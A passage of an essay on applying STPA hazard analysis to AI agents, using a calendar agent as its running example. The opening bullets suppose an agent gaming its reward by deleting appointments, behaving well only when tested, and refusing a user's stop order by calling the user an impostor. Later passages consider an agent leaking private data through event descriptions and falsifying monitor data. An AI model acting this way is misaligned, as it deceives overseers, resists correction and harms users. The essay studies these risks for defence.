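- The developers want the agent to resolve clashes, but reward it for a calendar without clashes. Tests do not reveal the difference, and in use the agent deletes appointments. AI researchers call this outer misalignment.
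- The reward is right, but during training the agent acquires another goal that happens to score well, such as pleasing whoever wrote to it last. This is inner misalignment.
- The agent recognises when developers are testing it, and behaves well until they are less likely to notice.
- The user orders the agent to stop, and it refuses by claiming that the user is an impostor.

People may be able to describe a hostile system without being able to control it. Barrett and colleagues note that analysts have applied STPA to organisations in which a chief executive controls thousands of people who collectively know far more. They acknowledge that an AI could differ in speed and in the scale of its deception. Another weakness of the comparison is that employees have different interests and some will report a colleague's fraud, whereas a thousand copies of one model may all have the same goal.

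*The Moral Compass as a Design Constraint* expresses more confidence than Barrett and colleagues do that such methods can cope with AGI. It calls human factors the essential toolkit for defining the constraints a safe AGI would need, and treats alignment as a control problem at several levels, from the machine up to the institutions that govern it. One of its proposals is a display that shows people the system's safe limits. This could help supervisors notice trouble early, but only if the display's data come from a source the AI cannot falsify.

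In a more modest approach, the analyst goes back through the commands and asks what a hostile agent could do with each one. This does not require knowing what the AI wants. For the calendar agent, it exposes a gap in the published privacy specification, which restricts only `send_email`. In most shared calendars, attendees can read an event's description, so the agent could use `update_event` to write the reason for the change into Bob's meeting. A well-meaning agent might do the same to be helpful. The privacy rule therefore has to cover everything the agent writes where other people can read it.

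### What to do about hazards nobody has found

Doshi and colleagues had only three tools to consider and checked their rules with a formal model, but their specification left that gap. No hazard analysis is guaranteed to find every hazard, as Barrett and colleagues acknowledge.

An analyst can, however, show which questions somebody asked. Three tools and four kinds of unsafe command make 12 boxes, and a web browser would add at least four more. Tetteh and colleagues' tool creates such boxes automatically and records who decided what. If the leak through `update_event` later happens, the developers can look up the box for updates that cause a hazard. If the entry reads "harmless, because only the user sees descriptions", they know which assumption was wrong and can look for it elsewhere. Raeisdanaei and colleagues' library links such entries to the software, so the developers could also find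 the code that relies on the assumption.

Recording where an analysis lacked information is also useful. Carlucci and colleagues turned each requirement they could not check from public evidence into a specific disclosure request that a regulator could make.

Two separate analyses can give a rough idea of how much both have missed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching and marking some, releasing them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same arithmetic works for hazards. If one team finds 40, another finds 30, and 20 are on both lists, the estimated total is

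40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60

The teams have found 50 different hazards between them, so about ten may be missing. This estimate assumes that the teams worked independently and that every hazard is equally easy to find. But people with similar training tend to find the same hazards, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. The estimate is therefore more useful as a warning that hazards are missing than as a count of them.

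Repeating the analysis matters because the system changes after release. Dobbe cites Rasmussen's conclusion that systems tend to drift towards higher risk, especially under pressure to cut costs. Audits, accident investigations and reporting systems can reveal this drift and show where the original analysis was wrong. But people often fail to report problems because the form is confusing, nobody follows up, or they fear the report will be used against them.

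With the calendar agent, Bob may be the only person who notices the leak, but he is not a customer and has no obvious way to tell the developers. A link in each automatic email would let him report it.

Repeated analysis works best when early failures are small. A company can learn from an awkward email and correct the rules the next day. If the first failure could be irreversible, the company has to rely much more on the initial analysis, which is a good reason to give the system very little autonomy at first.

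### Who decides which losses count

STPA starts from stakeholders' losses, so someone has to choose the stakeholders. In the process Doshi and colleagues describe, the analyst also decides which losses are important enough to address. The calendar agent's developers have a commercial reason to care about the user, who may cancel a subscription. Bob pays them nothing, and the analysis will cover his wasted hour only if they decide to include it.

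In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud, and many fell deeply into debt and had to sell their homes. The Dutch data protection agency concluded that the authorities had used a risk classification system. Dobbe argues that the designers should have considered what a wrong classification would do to a family's finances and health. They could then have written constraints against unjustified accusations and given families a proper way to challenge a decision.

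Although this is easy to say in hindsight, fraud investigators would probably list undetected fraud as the main loss, while a parent who depended on the benefit would be much more likely to mention a false accusation. Dobbe warns that safety methods can entrench existing power relationships, and wants the people who need protection to help design the system and its controls.

The same issue arises on a larger scale in expert reports. The *International AI Safety Report*, to which 96 experts contributed, groups the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Dobbe objects that the report does not discuss how complete this list is or how the contributors decided what to include. A fuller explanation would let readers see whose concerns shaped the list, though it would not make the list complete.

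Inviting more people also produces more disagreement. Suppose a company asks the user, the employer and the colleagues what the calendar agent should do after moving a meeting. Their answers are invented.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Send only the new time | Ask the user each time | Send the time and the reason |
| Employer | Ask the user each time | Send the time and the reason | Send only the new time |
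| Colleagues | Send the time and the reason | Send only the new time | Ask the user each time |

Two of the three prefer sending only the time over asking the user, two prefer asking the user over sending the reason, and two prefer sending the reason over sending only the time, so every option loses a majority vote to one of the others. Arrow's impossibility theorem generalises this problem by showing that, with three or more options, no rule for combining people's rankings can satisfy a short list of reasonable fairness conditions in every case. Barrett and colleagues use the theorem to explain why governments, companies and the public may fail to agree on one set of safety constraints, even if they all want constraints.

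People's preferences often overlap enough for them to agree despite the theorem. But the theorem does mean that a better voting rule cannot always settle a disagreement, so somebody needs the authority to choose. The analysis should record who chose and which objections they overruled.

### When two constraints conflict

The calendar agent can usually meet both its privacy and notification requirements by sending Bob the new time without the reason. But suppose that at a quarter to twelve the policy engine cannot determine whether the agent's email contains anything private, so it asks the user, who is already in the clinic's waiting room with her phone off. If the engine waits for her reply, Bob will go to an empty room, but if it sends the email, it may reveal her appointment.

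The best solution is a design that avoids the conflict. The developers could write a standard notice with only the meeting's title and its old and new times, and have the engine send it whenever the user doesn't answer within five minutes. Bob then gets the information he needs, and the agent can't add an explanation.

Redesign cannot remove some conflicts between constraints, so developers must decide which constraint takes precedence. A sensible guide is to favour the one that prevents the less reversible harm. Bob can recover from a wasted hour, but nobody can make him forget someone else's diagnosis, so in an ordinary office privacy should usually come first.

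In a hospital, the order of priority might be different. If Bob is a surgeon and the meeting is where he learns that a patient has a dangerous allergy, a late notice could lead to the patient's death. So a developer who sells the same agent to offices and hospitals cannot set one order for all customers. Before the agent starts moving meetings, each customer needs to know which constraint takes priority.
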